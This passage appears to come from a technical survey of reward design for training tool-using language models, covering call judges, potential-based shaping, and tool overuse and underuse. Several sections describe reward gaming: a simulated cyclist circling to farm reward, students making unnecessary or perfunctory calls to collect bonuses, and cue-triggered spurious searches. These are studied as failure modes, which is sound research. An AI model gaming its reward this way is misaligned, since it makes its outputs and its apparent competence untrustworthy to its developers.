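The judge affects only the tool-using side of the comparison. Any loss in success from omitting every call appears only in D, the success rate without tools. A judge that only deducts makes J zero or negative, so it can slow or reverse the growth of tool use but cannot speed it up.

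Suppose the student is right 70% of the time with a tool and 50% without, as might happen with yes-or-no questions. If each deduction is 0.5, an average of 0.4 deductions per rollout cancels the benefit of the tool. If the average is higher, the student uses the tool less and less, even though its answers get worse, unless it learns to make the helpful calls without the ones the judge penalises. Such declines also occur in practice, and one later comparison found that penalising calls without rewarding useful ones reduced useful calls as well.

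In PPO, the value function can penalise an omission even when the final answer is right. In the Paris and Oslo question, suppose each useful call earns a reward of 1 and a correct answer earns another 1. After the Paris call, the student looks up Oslo's temperature 80% of the time and then always answers correctly. The other 20% of the time it guesses the temperature, and half of these guesses lead to a correct answer.

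After the Paris call, a student that looks up Oslo earns another 2 points, and one that guesses earns 0.5 on average. An accurate value function therefore predicts 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 at that point. With an outcome reward alone, it would predict 0.9.

| What the student does after the Paris call | Return with call rewards | Advantage with call rewards | Advantage with outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
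| Looks up Oslo, answers correctly | 2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Guesses, answers correctly | 1 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Guesses, answers wrongly | 0 | −1.7 | −0.9 |

With call rewards, even the lucky guess has a negative advantage, because the value function's estimate included a reward for the Oslo call. The judge never scored the omission, but the student missed points it usually earns. With the outcome reward alone, the lucky guess earns the same reward as the lookup.

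This could explain why StepTool, which rewarded the calls, raised recall while PPO with only a final reward left it almost unchanged. Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it holds only if useful calls still have a positive reward after the unspecified normalisation.

An error analysis by Yu and colleagues fits the explanation loosely. They sorted the failures of StepTool and of rejection-sampling fine-tuning into four types.

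| Type of error | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | StepTool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool, or a necessary tool not called | 12.01% | 7.86% | 35% |
| Call to a tool that doesn't exist | 2.15% | 1.00% | 53% |
| Right tool, wrong arguments | 1.60% | 0.96% | 40% |
| Malformed call | 1.12% | 0.24% | 79% |

The error type that includes omitted calls is the most common, and it shrank least in relative terms. One would expect this if step scores correct faulty calls directly and missing calls only indirectly. But the comparison is rough, because Yu and colleagues count omitted calls and wrong tool choices together, so it doesn't show how many omissions disappeared.

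### When the indirect penalties fail

The value function predicts what this student usually earns, which may be far less than a better student would earn. Suppose the student looks up Oslo only 5% of the time and guesses otherwise. The predicted return after the Paris call is then about 0.58. A correct guess earns 1 and gets an advantage of about +0.4, so training reinforces it. A wrong guess gets a negative advantage, but guesses on average earn only about 0.08 less than predicted. The value function therefore discourages occasional omissions much better than habitual ones.

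A wrong answer is reliably penalised only if the outcome reward scores it as wrong. If the student invents a temperature for Oslo that is plausible for the season, a judge without the correct answer, like GPT-4 in StepTool, may well accept it. In the formula, this raises the measured value of D above the true success rate, so calling the tool appears less useful than it is.

Even when a failure is recognised, the policy update can't directly raise the probability of the missing call, because it contains only actions that the student took. It can lower the probability of the guess, which raises the probability of the alternatives. For example, after the Paris call, a student might guess 10 degrees for Oslo with a probability of 60%, guess 20 degrees with 35%, and look up the temperature with 5%. If training lowers the first guess to 50% and the other two keep their relative odds, the second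 guess rises to about 44% and the lookup only to about 6%, so most of the lost probability goes to another guess. Training can reinforce the lookup itself only after the student tries it and succeeds.

When a rollout with several steps fails, the outcome reward also penalizes its good calls. With that reward alone, call A in the four-rollout example gets −1.73 in the failed rollout and +0.58 in each of the two successful rollouts that contain it. The total is −0.58, so training on this group makes a necessary call less likely because the student omitted a different one. Guessing without any call gets +0.58. The judge that only deducts widens the gap, giving call A −0.90 and guessing +0.90. With either judge that rewards useful calls, call A's total is positive and guessing's is negative. Call A gets +0.59 when the scores are added and +0.24 when they are averaged.

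Comparisons within a group also require at least one rollout that made the call. *IG-Search* (2026), a paper on a step-reward method for search, notes that rewards for whole rollouts provide almost no training signal when every attempt fails. If no attempt contains a call but some are right by luck, there is a signal, but it only teaches the student to prefer the lucky guesses.

Groups without a call become common once a student rarely uses tools. If a share $I$ of all rollouts use a tool, a group of $n$ rollouts contains no tool call with probability $(1-I)^n$. Hu, Lee and colleagues first trained a student on recorded solutions, most of which contained at least four tool calls, and then applied GRPO with an outcome reward and groups of five. The student initially used tools on 59.8% of the test questions, but on only 0.12% after 64 updates. If it used tools at the same rates in training,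 and equally often on every question, the share of groups containing a tool-using rollout would have fallen from 99% to 0.6%.

The decline in tool calls made sense at first because the student used tools badly. Before reinforcement learning, it answered 43.5% of the test questions correctly with tools available and 63.5% without them. But a student that has almost stopped calling tools has few chances to learn where better calls would help.

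Tool use can recover after falling to a low rate. Hu, Lee and colleagues trained another student on a selection of the same recordings with more reasoning before each call. Its tool use fell from 58.5% to 2.9% of questions after 16 updates, then rose to 19.1% by update 64. After 32 updates in their main comparison, having tools available raised this student's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points but still lowered the first student's by 2.7. The recovery fits the formula, under which tool use can grow again from a small share if the student's remaining calls succeed.

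A simple rule can penalise rollouts that make no tool calls at all. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026), which presents a method for training models to search knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), gives such rollouts no reward, even if the answer is correct. This would reduce the reward for the lucky guess in the example from 1 to 0. The rule makes sense when every question is supposed to require a search, but a single call satisfies it, so a student that makes call A and omits B can still get full reward if its guess is right. And if no rollout in a group contains a call, they all get zero, which again leaves GRPO with no difference in reward to learn from.

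### Scoring states instead of calls

Another option is to score the student's state and reward the student for reaching a better one. Every step changes the state, including a final answer, so an answer that comes too early can receive its own step reward. This is impossible when only calls are scored.

The classical version of this idea is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced for reinforcement learning in general. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which might estimate how close the learner is to its goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward of

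$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Progress earns a positive reward, and losing the same progress costs as much, apart from discounting.

Penalising movement away from the goal is important, as an experiment from 1998 shows. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, describes how two researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting a reward on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other. A student can similarly collect points from unnecessary calls with positive scores without getting closer to an answer. Wiewiora (2011) points out in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization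 are Equivalent* that no cycle of states brings a net benefit when the shaping rewards are based on a potential.

Ng and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it. The core of the proof is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. With shaping, it becomes

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

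The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so at any point in a rollout, calling a tool and answering directly lose the same amount, and whichever was better before is still better. Ng and colleagues also show that any other form of additional reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make an inferior policy optimal in some tasks.

For language agents, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists two of the guarantee's conditions. Shaping must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential must be zero once the rollout has ended. When the student gives its final answer, shaping therefore subtracts whatever potential the student has built up.

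In the four-rollout example, suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 after call A, and 1 after both A and B. The unnecessary call C doesn't change the potential.

| Rollout | Shaping rewards, step by step | Outcome | Total | Total without the final deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, right | A +0.5, B +0.5, answer −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A only, wrong | A +0.5, answer −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
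| No call, right by luck | answer 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C, right | A +0.5, B +0.5, C 0, answer −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second rollout, call A now earns a positive reward, and the answer earns a negative one at the step where the student should have made call B. But the totals are the same as with the outcome reward alone, so the lucky guess still scores the same as the careful rollout. Shaping that satisfies the theorem can't fix this, because it never changes which action is best.

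Such shaping can still speed up learning, though a poor potential can slow it down. Wiewiora proves that, for algorithms that learn a value for each action, shaping is equivalent to starting with different estimates of those values. According to Klassen, the ideal potential would be the expected return under optimal behaviour. With this potential, if the student could reach a 90% chance of success by making the missing call, an immediate answer would get −0.9 if wrong and +0.1 if right. A guess that succeeds half of the time would average −0.4, so the omission would be penalised at the step where it occurs. However, someone would have to know or estimate that 90%, including in states where the student never makes the call.

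The last column of the table shows the total if the student keeps the potential at the end. The careful rollout now scores one point more than the guess, and the unnecessary call doesn't change the total. Unlike the averaged scores, this total is also lower when call B is missing. A student that makes only call A and then guesses correctly gets 1.5, half a point less than the careful rollout. But the scheme no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same in every task, and no reward that adds an incentive to gather information can. A student that already knows the answer would earn more by collecting the evidence anyway.

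Recent methods for search use the likelihood of the correct answer as the potential. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) rewards each stretch of reasoning, together with its tool call, by how much it raises the probability that a teacher model assigns to the correct answer. *TIPS* describes this guidance as policy-invariant in the sense of the theorem. If the outcome reward favours guessing on some question, truly invariant guidance will not change that.

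Wang and colleagues also use the likelihood of the correct answer, but they show the scoring model only the question and the documents retrieved so far, so the student can't raise its score by hinting at the answer in its reasoning. The method credits each search with the increase in potential from just before the search to the end of the rollout, relative to other rollouts of the same question. A search that finds no new documents gets no positive credit, even if a later search raises the potential.

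On seven question-answering benchmarks, this raised the average share of exactly correct answers over ordinary GRPO by 1.0 percentage point for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also provided a useful signal in over 97% of the groups in which every rollout failed. That signal depends on the rollouts retrieving different documents. If none of them searches, their potentials are identical and the group still provides no training signal.

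Wang and colleagues score states, but they add the resulting credit only to the student's searches and the reasoning before each one. The final answer receives only the outcome reward. Suppose two rollouts begin with the same useful search, but the student stops after it in one and finds another important document in the other. The first rollout ends with a lower potential, and the lower credit goes to its only search rather than to the decision to stop. To register an omission where it happens, a method has to evaluate the state and attach the result to the step that ended the search.

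### Audits that examine only executed calls

Evaluations of tool use can have the same gap as the training rewards. Hu, Lee and colleagues used GPT-6.1-Sol to audit their students' decisions on two sets of mathematics problems. The judge assessed whether the first call in a rollout was justified, whether each call used a suitable tool with suitable arguments, and whether the student used the results of its code correctly. For the first two questions, the judge's input included only what had happened up to the call, so a lucky outcome couldn't affect its assessment.

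The audit sampled only rollouts in which the student had tried to call a tool. Hu, Lee and colleagues state that their rates don't measure how often a student answered directly when a tool would have helped. After the 32 updates that preceded the audit, both students used tools on only about 5% of the questions across five benchmarks, so the audit excluded most of their decisions. A student that needs a tool on 100 questions but calls one only on the most obvious question could have a perfect rate of justified calls despite 99 omissions.

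Hu, Lee and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without tools. This comparison includes direct answers, but it measures the net effect of having tools available. A student that gains 1.2 points may have missed many more questions on which a call would have helped. The comparison cannot identify those questions because it never forces a call where the student chose not to make one.

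## Unnecessary calls: which judges reward them and which penalise them

A judge can score an unnecessary call because it appears in the rollout, unlike an omitted one. Whether the call gets a low score depends on what the developers ask the judge. In current systems, they ask one or more of four questions: did the call succeed, did it contribute to the result, is its output relevant, and was the tool necessary? The answer to the first three can be yes even when the student didn't need the call.

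### Four questions about the same call

StepTool scores success and contribution. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that assesses relevance, and Yang and colleagues use one that assesses necessity. The table applies all four criteria to simple examples.

| Executed call | Did it succeed? | Did it contribute? | Is the output relevant? | Was the tool necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
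| Looks up today's weather in Paris | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looks up the same weather again a moment later | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the judge sees only this call |
| Uses a calculator for 7 + 5 | Yes | Yes, the answer uses the 12 | Yes | No |
| Searches the web during an arithmetic problem | Yes | No | Usually not | No |

The last three calls are unnecessary because the student already has the weather, can add 7 and 5 itself, and gets no help with the problem from the web search. A judge of contribution can catch the repeated weather lookup but will probably approve the calculator call, because its result appears in the answer. A judge of necessity catches the calculator call but may approve the repeated lookup.

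The judge that Yang and colleagues used has that second gap. Its prompt defines a tool call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer the question correctly without the tool at some point. The judge receives the question, the type of tool and the input to the call, but not the earlier steps, so the second weather lookup looks exactly like the first. It can detect that a question doesn't require a search, but not that the student has already searched enough.

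### Relevant crops that the student may not need

Hou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images by writing short Python programs, for example to crop and enlarge part of an image. They had noticed that earlier models often gave the right answer after cropping the wrong place. They had GPT-4o check the crops behind correct answers on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs. Only 57% of one earlier model's correct answers and 43% of another's came with a crop that showed an object from the question.

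To improve this, they added a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, that reads the question and the output of each call. They didn't give it the student's code or reasoning, because judging those was unreliable and expensive in early experiments. The judge decides whether the output provides any useful evidence. A crop that shows one of two relevant objects passes, while a huge crop in which the object is barely visible should fail.

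This question doesn't test whether the student needed the crop, so a crop of a sign passes even if the student could already read the sign in the full image. Hou and colleagues limit the incentive to make unnecessary calls in other ways. They average the scores over the calls in a rollout and give the final answer more weight than the calls. For tasks that don't require searching an image, they decided in advance to keep the call reward close to zero, even when the output is relevant, and to deduct only for clear misuse, such as repeated crops that change nothing.

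The limits seem to work. On three visual search benchmarks, most of the trained student's rollouts contained one or two calls, and at most 1% contained three or more. The student's crops were also more relevant than those of DeepEyes, one of the earlier models. On V*, the student gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on 68.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. But both models answered 84.8% of questions correctly, so the more relevant crops didn't come with higher accuracy.

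Another experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that many relevant crops weren't needed. They blanked out, replaced or removed every image that the tools returned, and checked whether the student's behaviour changed. Its reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, which they take as evidence that it uses the crops. Its final answer changed in only 8% to 10%, so on most questions the student reached the same answer without any usable crop. This doesn't measure need exactly, because an unchanged answer may have been wrong both times.

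### A model trained to score calls

Developers can train a smaller model to act as judge instead of prompting a general one. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR.

Ma and colleagues took 15,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 attempt them with a search tool. DeepSeek-R1 then reread each rollout and gave every call two labels, each 0 or 1. The first, which they call necessity, records whether the call made substantive progress towards completing the task. The second, quality, records whether the call used the tool correctly and with reasonable inputs. The final label is the product of the two, so a call gets a 1 only if both labels are 1.

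Despite its name, the necessity label marks whether a call contributes to the answer. The calculator call for 7 + 5 would probably pass because it makes progress towards the answer, although the student didn't need it. The label does rule out calls that make no progress.

Ma and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 of these labelled rollouts. They replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single probability at the end of each tool result. Scorers with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters worked best, and the 7-billion-parameter version did worse, possibly because it overfitted the small dataset.

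A weakness of the training data is that DeepSeek-R1 both made and labelled the calls, so the scorer learned from one model's judgements of its own work. The students it later scored were much smaller and probably make different mistakes. StepTool avoids this mismatch by having GPT-4 score the student's own calls. The scorer still transferred to some extent. When it picked the best of several rollouts from a 7-billion-parameter search model, it beat a majority vote over their answers.

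Ma and colleagues added the scores to an outcome reward in reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after they added the scorer, across seven search benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student and task | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, search | 32.8 → 34.9 | 42.3 → 43.5 |
| 7B, search | 37.9 → 40.0 | 46.9 → 48.6 |
| 1.5B, mathematics with Python | 41.5 → 43.5 | 43.2 → 45.4 |
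| 7B, mathematics with Python | 51.8 → 53.4 | 52.2 → 53.7 |

The scorer helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. That consistency is more convincing than any single result. For example, about two thirds of the smallest student's gain with GRPO comes from one mathematics competition, AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. On the search tasks, switching from PPO to GRPO made a far bigger difference than adding the scorer.

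Ma and colleagues also compared the two labels directly, which isolates the effect of what the judge is asked. A scorer trained only on quality led to the lowest accuracy, which they attribute to excessive tool use. A scorer trained only on progress reduced the number of calls, but the student may have made them less well. Combining the two gave the best accuracy and a fairly stable number of calls. So a judge that checks only whether calls are well made can encourage too many of them, and adding even a rough check of their usefulness limits this.

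### The same scores can encourage or discourage calls

The scorer's output is never negative. With PPO, Ma and colleagues multiply it by 0.05 and add the result at the end of each call, so every additional call with a positive score increases the total. Any sum of positive scores creates this incentive to make unnecessary calls, but the small weight limits it. The student can search at most five times, which earns no more than 0.25, while a correct answer earns 1. Much larger weights put too much emphasis on tool use.

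With GRPO, the same non-negative scores can have the opposite effect. GRPO subtracts an average, so a call with a below-average score gets a negative reward. When Ma and colleagues pooled the scores of all calls in a group before subtracting, the student learned to make fewer calls rather than good ones.

A plausible explanation is that later calls tend to score lower. Suppose first searches in a group average 0.9, third searches average 0.5, and the overall average is 0.7. A typical third search then gets a negative reward even when the question requires it, and the student can avoid the penalty by stopping earlier.

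Ma and colleagues fixed the problem by comparing first calls only with other first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. This raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5% in their experiments. It also makes the rewards at each position average zero across the group, so an ordinary third call gets no reward, an unusually useful one gets a bonus, and a poor one gets a penalty. The student no longer gains just by making more or fewer calls.

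### How outcome rewards increase the number of calls

Unnecessary calls can also increase without a judge. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They fine-tuned the models on recorded examples, then used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, allowing up to 16 calls per problem. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls on validation problems from AIME 2024 and 2025.

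To estimate a reasonable maximum number of calls, Zeng and colleagues sampled the student 1,024 times per problem before reinforcement learning. They took the largest number of calls in any successful attempt at each problem and averaged these over the problems. The trained students made more calls than this, which suggests overuse. But they had also become much better at these problems, and a student that has learned to solve harder problems may have good reason to make more calls.

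A second experiment gives better evidence. Zeng and colleagues continued training the same student but deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers.

| Test set | Accuracy, outcome reward only | Calls | Accuracy with the deduction | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

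The average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The whole decline came from AIME 2024, where accuracy fell by 4 points, or little more than one of the 30 problems. A 32-billion-parameter student made 61% fewer calls with the deduction, and its accuracy rose on two of the three test sets. These students could therefore learn to do without most of the calls they had learned to make.

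Zeng and colleagues explain the growth by arguing that if calls carry no penalty, any call that raises the chance of success, even by one hundredth of a percentage point, is worth making. This mechanism underlies the growth formula of Hu, Lee and colleagues.

It also explains why outcome rewards sometimes have the opposite effect. When Hou and colleagues trained their image model on accuracy alone, it increasingly answered without tools. They had found that models without prior fine-tuning on tool use were right less often when they wrote code than when they answered directly. Outcome rewards reinforce whatever works better for the student at that point, regardless of how many calls it makes.

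### Bonuses that count the best call or any call

Some developers reward tool use because their students hardly use tools at first. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The student could zoom into an image, rotate or flip it, and draw points and lines. In the first stage of training, it practised using the tools and received rewards based on known correct uses, such as the region it should enlarge. In the second stage, rewards depended only on its answers and their format.

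One version of the first-stage reward scored the entire rollout. Dong and colleagues report that this version alone led to very high call rates and many redundant actions, which they attribute to rewarding any call regardless of its usefulness. Their formula differs slightly from that explanation, because it uses the score of the best call in the rollout. Additional calls don't each earn a reward, but they carry no penalty and provide another chance at a high score. If each zoom has a 30% chance of finding the right region, five zooms succeed at least once 83% of the time, and ten 97%. The student could make up to ten calls, so trying many regions was a good strategy.

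To counter this, they averaged the best-call reward with a second one that scored only the tool use on the image the student named in its answer, so the student had to recognise which attempt had worked. The number of calls settled between the high rate under the best-call reward and the low rate under the second reward alone. On a benchmark of rotated documents, the combination scored 77.3%, compared with 60.3% for the best-call reward alone. But on two of the three chart and table benchmarks, the best-call reward alone did slightly better, so the redundant calls didn't lower scores everywhere.

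Dong and colleagues also tested a simpler bonus from DeepEyes, given to rollouts with a correct answer and at least one call. This raised tool use only modestly, as one would expect, since a second call earns no further bonus. But it encouraged perfunctory calls, as the student often wrote its answer first and used the tools afterwards, when they could no longer help.

### Deductions for unnecessary calls

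Zeng and colleagues deducted 0.05 per call, which requires no judge but penalises necessary and unnecessary calls equally. The deduction works because it is small. A correct answer receives +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer after 16 calls still receives 0.2, far more than a wrong one. If a call raises the chance of success from 80% to 82.5%, the gain in expected reward offsets the deduction.

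A judge can deduct more selectively. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate a computer through mouse clicks and keystrokes. It puts every step into one of nine classes. For example, completing part of the task earns 0.15, while an ordinary correct step earns 0. The judge deducts 0.05 for a detour or for repeating an action whose result the agent has already seen, unless a later step needs the repetition. It can recognise repetitions because it works from a written timeline of the whole rollout, which the necessity judge of Yang and colleagues lacks.

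Wan and colleagues average the step scores so that a longer rollout doesn't earn more. In one test, adding these scores to the judge's overall rating raised the agent's success rate on new presentation-editing tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically differed by about 2 points. But the judge found only 33% of the steps that human annotators had marked as errors, and the annotators disagreed with more than half of its flags. Both figures cover wrong actions and false claims of success as well as pointless repetitions.

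### The necessity judge in *Spurious Tool Use*

The students that Yang and colleagues trained learned to search whenever a prompt contained a cue that had accompanied factual questions in training. An outcome reward does little to prevent this, because a student can search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

They built a training set of 1,000 questions to produce the problem. Half were factual questions from Natural Questions, for which web search helps, and half were mathematics problems from DeepMath, for which Python helps. Every factual question carried an irrelevant cue, and the mathematics problems had none. They tried three cues in separate training runs: a tag that looks like a reference to a web index, the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction to put the final answer between certain markers. They trained the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO.

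The student attempted each mathematics problem with and without the cue. The test used new DeepMath problems and GSM8K, which wasn't part of the training. The table gives the difference in search rates in percentage points, which shows how much searching the cue caused.

| Cue | DeepMath, outcome reward only | DeepMath, with the judge | GSM8K, outcome reward only | GSM8K, with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
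| Web index tag | +19.9 | 0.0 | +39.2 | 0.0 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | +7.7 | +0.2 | +20.1 | +0.1 |
| Answer format | +21.7 | 0.0 | +9.5 | +0.3 |

Students trained on the same questions without cues showed differences of less than 2 points.

Yang and colleagues also attached programming cues, such as a Python notebook header, to the mathematics problems, but this did little to make the student use Python on factual questions. They suggest that a student forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, the student's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. That fits their explanation, but they compared only two tools and two kinds of question, so something else about search could be responsible.

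The meaning of the cue also matters. When the programming cues were attached to factual questions, they raised the search rate on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. The effect also depends on how strongly the cue is associated with factual questions. For the answer-format cue, the effect was 8 to 12 points when 80% or 90% of the questions with the cue were factual, and about zero at 70%.

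Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano as a judge that deducted 0.5 for each unnecessary call. They gave no bonus for necessary calls, to avoid encouraging calls for their own sake. Dong and colleagues' best-call reward shows that this concern is justified.

With the judge, the effect of all three cues dropped to between 0.0 and 0.3 points. Accuracy on problems with a cue was higher than with the outcome reward alone in all six comparisons. On GSM8K with the web index tag, for example, it rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Yang and colleagues also write that accuracy was at least as high as after training without cues, which is true in five of the six cases. The exception is DeepMath with the web index tag, where the student trained with the judge scored 55.2% and the one trained without cues scored 59.0%.

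### What the mathematics results leave open

For the student trained with the judge, Yang and colleagues report results only on mathematics problems, where its search rate was practically zero with and without the cue. This could mean that the student has learned when to search, or that it has stopped searching altogether. Testing it on factual questions would distinguish the two. They report such tests on Natural Questions and 2Wiki for other versions of the student, but not for this one.

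How well the outcome reward protects useful searches depends on how often the judge wrongly labels them unnecessary. Suppose one search raises the chance of answering a factual question correctly from 25% to 55%, roughly the difference between the untrained and trained students on Natural Questions. The search then adds 0.3 to the expected reward. If the judge mislabels it with probability q, the expected deduction is 0.5q, so searching remains worthwhile if q is below 60%. If the question requires two searches, the limit falls to 30%. A judge that can answer many of the questions without searching could plausibly be wrong that often on easy facts.

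Such errors matter because the deduction is large. Yang and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtract 0.5 for each call the judge rejects. A correct answer with two rejected calls therefore scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with no calls, and one with three scores −0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects a call, that call must raise the student's accuracy by 50 percentage points to offset the deduction.

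The results don't show what happened to Python calls either. The judge scored those too, and under its prompt, trivial arithmetic and double-checking count as unnecessary. Some Python calls are presumably useful on DeepMath, but Yang and colleagues report only search rates for mathematics problems. Accuracy didn't drop much, which suggests little harm was done. But their students hardly improved at mathematics during training, so accuracy may not reveal whether they lost useful calls.

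Each result comes from a single training run with one random seed and 30 updates, about two passes through the 1,000 questions. An effect of 39 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the judge removed the effect for three different cues. Differences of a few points in accuracy, including the 59.0% against 55.2% on DeepMath, could be due to chance. Thirty updates are too few to show whether a student would gradually give up useful searches during longer training.

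Yang and colleagues also didn't compare the judge with a flat deduction for every search. On mathematics problems, a flat deduction could have reduced the search rate to zero just as well, since none of the searches were worth keeping. A judge is worth using only if it doesn't penalise the calls that the student needs, and that advantage would appear on the factual questions.

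## When the judge knows more or less than the student

A web search for the capital of Burkina Faso is unnecessary only if the model already knows the answer, so whether a judge should penalise the search depends on the student. But the judges described so far have at most indirect evidence of what the student could do without the tool, such as a remark in its reasoning that it is unsure. Yang and colleagues' necessity judge lacks even that, because it sees only the question and the call, and it assesses the call by what "a competent model" would need. It therefore gives the same verdict to two students that send the same search for the same question, even if only one of them knows the answer.

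Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) object in *Knowing When to Ask* that the GPT-4 scores in StepTool reflect GPT-4's assessment, not the competence of the model being trained.

### Measuring what a particular student needs

The direct way to find out whether a student needs a tool is to take the tool away, as Cheng and colleagues do in their ten-run test. For a model f and a question x, they define need as

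$$n_f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all } N \text{ answers are correct} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here N is ten. The subscript f distinguishes this label from labels that a human or a strong model assigns, which are the same for every student.

Other researchers use different rules to decide when a question needs the tool. Kumar, Wu and Suley count a question as beyond the student only if all of five attempts without tools fail. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as needing the tool if the model fails when it has to answer without it. The choice of rule makes a big difference for questions the student sometimes gets right. The table shows the probability that each rule labels a question as needing the tool, assuming independent runs and a single attempt for Sun and colleagues' rule.

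| Student's accuracy without the tool | Any of ten attempts fails | One attempt fails | All of five attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 59% |

If the student answers a question correctly half of the time, the strictest rule almost always classifies the question as needing a tool, and the loosest almost never does. More runs also make Cheng and colleagues' rule stricter. Averaged over four models, the share of arithmetic questions classified as needing a calculator rose from 26.2% with five runs to 34.7% with fifteen.

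None of these rules checks whether the tool would help. A student may fail without a search and still fail with one because the search returns nothing useful. *AdaVDR* (2026), which presents a method for answering questions about videos, covers this case by defining a call as necessary only if it retrieves useful information that the model in question can't recover without it.

Models differ too much for one set of labels to fit them all, whatever the rule for deciding when a tool is needed. By Cheng and colleagues' standard, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on 14% of the arithmetic questions and Llama-3.2-3B on 52%. Labels that were correct for one model on every question would be wrong for the other on at least 38% of them. Kumar, Wu and Suley found a smaller gap with their looser rule. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model needed search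 on 57% of them and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family on 68%.

### Two ways to misjudge a call

A judge that knows the answer may mark a call as unnecessary even when the student needs it. Suppose, for illustration, that the student is right 95% of the time with a search and 50% of the time without one, because it has to guess between two answers. A correct answer earns 1. The judge marks the search as unnecessary and deducts 0.5, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

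Searching then earns an average reward of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, while guessing earns 0.50. Training therefore reinforces guessing, even though the student is wrong ten times as often when it guesses.

A judge can also make the opposite error, rewarding a call that seems sensible even though the student could already answer without it. This can happen because the judge doesn't know the answer itself, or because it checks only whether the call is relevant. For example, it may reward a search by another student that is right 95% of the time with or without the search.

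| Accuracy without → with search | Judge's response to the search | Value of searching | Value of answering directly | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 95% | Deducts 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Guessing, wrongly |
| 50% → 95% | No deduction | 0.95 | 0.50 | Searching, rightly |
| 95% → 95% | Deducts 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Answering, rightly |
| 95% → 95% | Adds 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.95 | Searching, wrongly |

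The same deduction is wrong for the first student but correct for the second, so a judge that can't distinguish between them must be wrong about one.

The harm each error does depends on the reward. If a judge only deducts, wrongly approving a call does little damage, since the call gets no extra reward, but wrongly rejecting one can make the student drop a useful habit. If a judge only adds reward, as in StepTool before normalisation, a low score for a needed call just reduces a bonus, while a high score for an unnecessary call encourages more of them. Small deductions and bonuses limit both problems. With a deduction of 0.05 instead of 0.5, searching would still be worth 0.90 to the first student.

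More rollouts don't solve the problem. Random errors would average out to a smaller deduction, but a judge that knows the answer to a question will probably reject the search for it every time. A more capable judge knows more answers, so if it relies on its own knowledge, it will make this error more often.

### Can a strong judge allow for a weaker student?

Describing the student in the judge's prompt might not solve this problem, because the judge would still have to estimate what such a model could do alone. Research on a related task, in which language models imitate human pupils, gives some reason to doubt that it could do this well. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models took a reading test in the role of Norwegian fifth-graders. The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average. The simulated pupils did far better, and the average rose towards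 98% with more capable models, even though the prompt included a reminder that a pupil may make mistakes.

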